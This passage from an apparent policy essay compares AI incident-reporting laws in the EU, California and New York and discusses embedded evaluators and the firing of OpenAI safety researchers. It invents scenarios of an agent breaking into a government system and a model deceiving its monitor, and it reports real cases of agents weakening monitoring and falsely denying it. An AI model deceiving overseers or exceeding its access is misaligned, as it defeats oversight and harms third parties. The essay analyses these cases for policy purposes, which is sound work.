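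- serious harm to property or the environment

Like the OECD's definition of an incident, this leaves out near misses.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses "critical safety incident" instead. The term covers four kinds of event involving a frontier model, which is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
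- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

On California's list, only deceiving the developer can be reportable when nobody is harmed. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody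 would probably not meet either threshold.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has almost the same definition, word for word. The two states differ mainly in what a company must do once an event meets the definition.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
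| Usual deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days in all, for companies following the EU's code | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Applies from | In practice, mostly December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

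California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but these fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

EU member states set the penalties for most high-risk systems. For the systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can fine companies and, if a company refuses an inspection, add daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The office must also publish its decisions against companies, including their names.

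California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislators reasoned that releasing a report could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, which is a fair concern if the report describes how someone stole a model. Each state will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Those totals won't reveal much if companies file only a few reports a year, and nobody outside government will be able to reclassify a case from the original description.

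### Europe's delayed rules

When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring or credit scoring and AI in some regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

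The omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, so Article 73 probably has almost nothing to apply to yet. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might therefore never have to report an incident with it.

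The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that made both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

Chatbots and agents are more likely to come under a different duty, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and that the European Commission's powers to enforce them begin a year later. A company can comply by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other suitable means.

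Companies that sign the code must update the authorities every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. A case that a volunteer submits to the AI Incident Database could therefore lead to an official report.

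The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 was open for comment until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The final wording may differ. The draft covers only high-risk systems, so it indicates how the Commission reads the definition of a serious incident but does not set rules for chatbots.

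### Three invented events

Suppose a large AI developer faces three problems in three weeks. In the first week, one of its agents breaks into a government computer system during an unrelated task and explores it without damaging anything. In the second, a user dies by suicide after months of long conversations with the company's chatbot. In the third, a model working inside the company deceives the software that monitors it but does no damage.

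| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Probably not reportable, unless it affected many people's rights | Not reportable | "Leads to" a listed harm; deception "against the frontier developer" |
| Suicide | Reportable if the chatbot probably contributed | Probably not reportable | "Directly or indirectly"; "loss of control" |
| Deceived monitor | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | "Leads to" a listed harm; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

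Nobody was hurt in the break-in and nothing stopped working, so most of the EU definition does not apply. Even if the agent had shut the system down for a week, the disruption would count only if it were irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include losing patient data or civil registries that nobody can restore.

The best argument for reporting is that the agent may have breached fundamental rights by reading people's private files. But the Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", so copying a million health records might qualify but opening one person's file would not.

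California and New York would not require a report, because there was no injury or billion-dollar loss and the clause on deception applies only when a model deceives its own developer. An agent could trick a government employee into giving it a password without meeting that definition. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal was roughly this kind of event, and these definitions would do little to help a government in Australia's position.

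Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU cybersecurity law requires operators of important services to report incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if none occurs. But an operator may not know that an AI agent got into its systems.

**The suicide.** Death is on the EU's list, so whether the suicide is reportable depends mainly on whether the chatbot contributed to it. Under the test for high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Indirect causes count. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

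There must also have been an "incident or malfunctioning". The Commission's examples include "unexpected system behaviour", which would fit a chatbot that encouraged suicide against its developer's rules. That description is harder to apply to a chatbot that behaved as designed and kept a lonely person talking. The company might also argue that an illness caused both the long conversations and the death. A drug company in that position would report the suspected reaction before arguing about its cause.

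The draft's definition of serious harm to health, which borrows from guidance on medical devices, includes death, a hospital stay, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. If the Commission read the definition the same way for chatbots, a company might have to report some cases that journalists call "AI psychosis".

In California and New York, a single death is reportable only if it resulted from stolen or altered weights or from a loss of control. Neither law defines "loss of control", but a chatbot that gives a user harmful replies is still running where and how its developer intended, so the suicide is probably not reportable under either law. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with catastrophes in mind, and New York has separate rules for chatbots, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions.

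The EU definition doesn't cover the case of the deceived monitor, because a malfunction without one of the listed harms is not a serious incident. California and New York have a clause that does, but a company could dispute whether each part of it is met.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques", so openly switching off a monitor might not count. The exception for tests covers a test designed to elicit deception, but probably not a test of hacking skill during which the model happened to deceive its developer. The hardest requirement to judge is the increase in catastrophic risk. Two engineers could agree on everything in the log and still disagree about whether the deception made a disaster with more than 50 casualties materially more likely.

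The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring show that whether a failure is reportable may depend on interpretation. If the only deception was one agent's false denial afterwards, the company could argue that the agent did not use deception to subvert the monitoring. The company's suggestion that this was "benign" over-persistence would also weigh against finding an increased risk of catastrophe. A developer's name for a failure can therefore affect whether it must be reported. Because reports are confidential, the public can't readily check whether OpenAI reported these cases.

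### Who judges, and when the clock starts

In all three invented cases, the developer is the first to apply the law's words. A member of the public may report a critical safety incident in California or New York, but officials are only required to review developers' reports. An ordinary member of the public would also have no way of knowing about the deceived monitor.

The developer's report can be very short. Both states require the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They do not require the logs, whereas drug companies must pass on the original reporter's words.

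New York's deadline is harder to postpone than California's. Suppose an engineer sees strong evidence on 1 March that a model deceived the company, but the company doesn't conclude that it did until 10 April. If "discovering" an incident means reaching that conclusion, California's deadline is 15 days later, on 25 April. New York's 72 hours start when the company learns enough to form a "reasonable belief", so its deadline could be 4 March. The company still judges what is reasonable, but the attorney general could later compare the dates in the log with the date of the report.

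The EU does more to protect the evidence. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation. The Commission's draft lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider. For systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also enter a company's premises and copy its records. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power, but New York's new office may write rules requiring more information after an incident.

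### How New York came to use California's wording

New York's legislators started with a different definition. A June 2025 draft on the New York State Senate website used the term "safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape or unauthorised access involving a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
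- unauthorised use of a model

The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This standard was high, but an event could meet it before anyone was hurt. The hypothetical break-in could have qualified because the agent acted on its own, and so could a foreign government's theft of a dangerous model.

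Under the wording New York later adopted, a theft of model weights is reportable only after it has led to death or bodily injury, unless another part of the definition applies. This seems a poor rule for a warning system, since officials could do the most about a theft before anyone used the model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers thefts that result in property damage.

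New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of California's text while keeping some of New York's provisions.

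According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul proposed a 15-day reporting deadline and wanted to require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

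Besides the definition, legislators gave up the June draft's requirement for an annual independent audit and its protections for whistleblowers. They also cut the fines it allowed from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the bill was also changed to make clear that a company reporting an incident can still argue that someone else was responsible.

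This history is evidence that industry lobbying helped weaken the bill, but it does not show that a company wrote or requested the new definition. There was also a good reason to copy California's definition, which was already law. Companies can use the same test in both states, and officials can compare the results.

An analysis by the California Legislature lists three campaign groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the sources of the bill that became the California law. In Sacramento, "source" usually means sponsor. The analysis does not identify who proposed the clause on deception.

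### Proposals for a wider system

SB 53 grew out of the work of an expert group that California's governor convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended adverse event reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection. The AI Safety Newsletter describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law.

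The legislature kept the idea of reporting but chose a far narrower definition than medicine's "adverse event", a term that leaves the cause open. One argument for the narrower definition is that if developers had to report every suicide by a chatbot user, officials would receive many cases in which the chatbot played no part, and might overlook those in which it did. But without such reports, analysts can't look for the patterns that drug regulators use to find unexpected harms.

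*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and describes any reporting system by seven choices. The right-hand column below shows how those choices apply to SB 53.

| Choice | Main options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable | Mainly alerting the government, with fines for failing to report |
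| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | Developers or the public, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security if someone is hurt |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus deception of the developer |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
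| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for developers |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Official review, possible sharing, annual totals |

Wei and Heim warn that a single system rarely achieves both policy goals, because people are less candid when their reports can lead to punishment. The FAA had NASA receive pilots' reports for the same reason. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

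They also recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people. They cite a study that estimated that the aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. In AI, too, a user's family or the owner of a hacked server may know something that the developer doesn't.

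Dixon and Frase, who wrote for Georgetown's CSET, propose a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Wei and Heim describe the plan as "federated", meaning that governments, companies and non-profits would all use the same reporting standard. Sidhu and colleagues add that a later version includes near misses. It would record the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances.

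This design would help with two of the invented events. The government whose system the agent entered could file a voluntary report if it noticed the intrusion, and the family of the user who died could file a citizen report. Neither would have to show that the developer had lost control of anything. The design would help less with the deceived monitor, because only people with access to the company's internal records (its employees and any outside evaluators it lets in) would know about it.

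### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

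OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements could give a second person access to the record and the chance to describe a failure in different words, which state reporting laws don't do. Anthropic's terms look stronger in one respect, because employee-like access should make it easier for METR to notice a problem that nobody asked it to investigate. At OpenAI, whether assessors can notice such problems depends largely on how broadly they and the company define the agreed scope.

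METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, whereas the bank examiners they have been compared to work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. None of the three laws requires a developer to give an outsider this kind of access. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved.

Redactions are sometimes necessary, for example to keep an unfixed security flaw secret, but readers still need to know when a company has removed something and why. SB 53 sensibly requires developers who redact the safety documents they must publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Evaluators' contracts could include the same rule and limit how long a company may delay a report, especially if the owner of an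 affected computer system does not yet know about the incident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell evaluators where to look, but a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely they can. On 9 October 2026, about a month before it announced its agreements with the four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

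OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

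Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably restrict how employees share sensitive information, even with an evaluator it chose. But if the rules are unclear or the penalty is dismissal, employees may stop telling evaluators about problems. The public can't judge which account fits without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

SB 53 protects some disclosures by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway.

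It is not publicly known whether anything the three researchers shared would meet that test. The provision protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Other labour laws may apply, but an employee who reports a deceived monitor to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general, even though METR is probably better equipped to understand the log.
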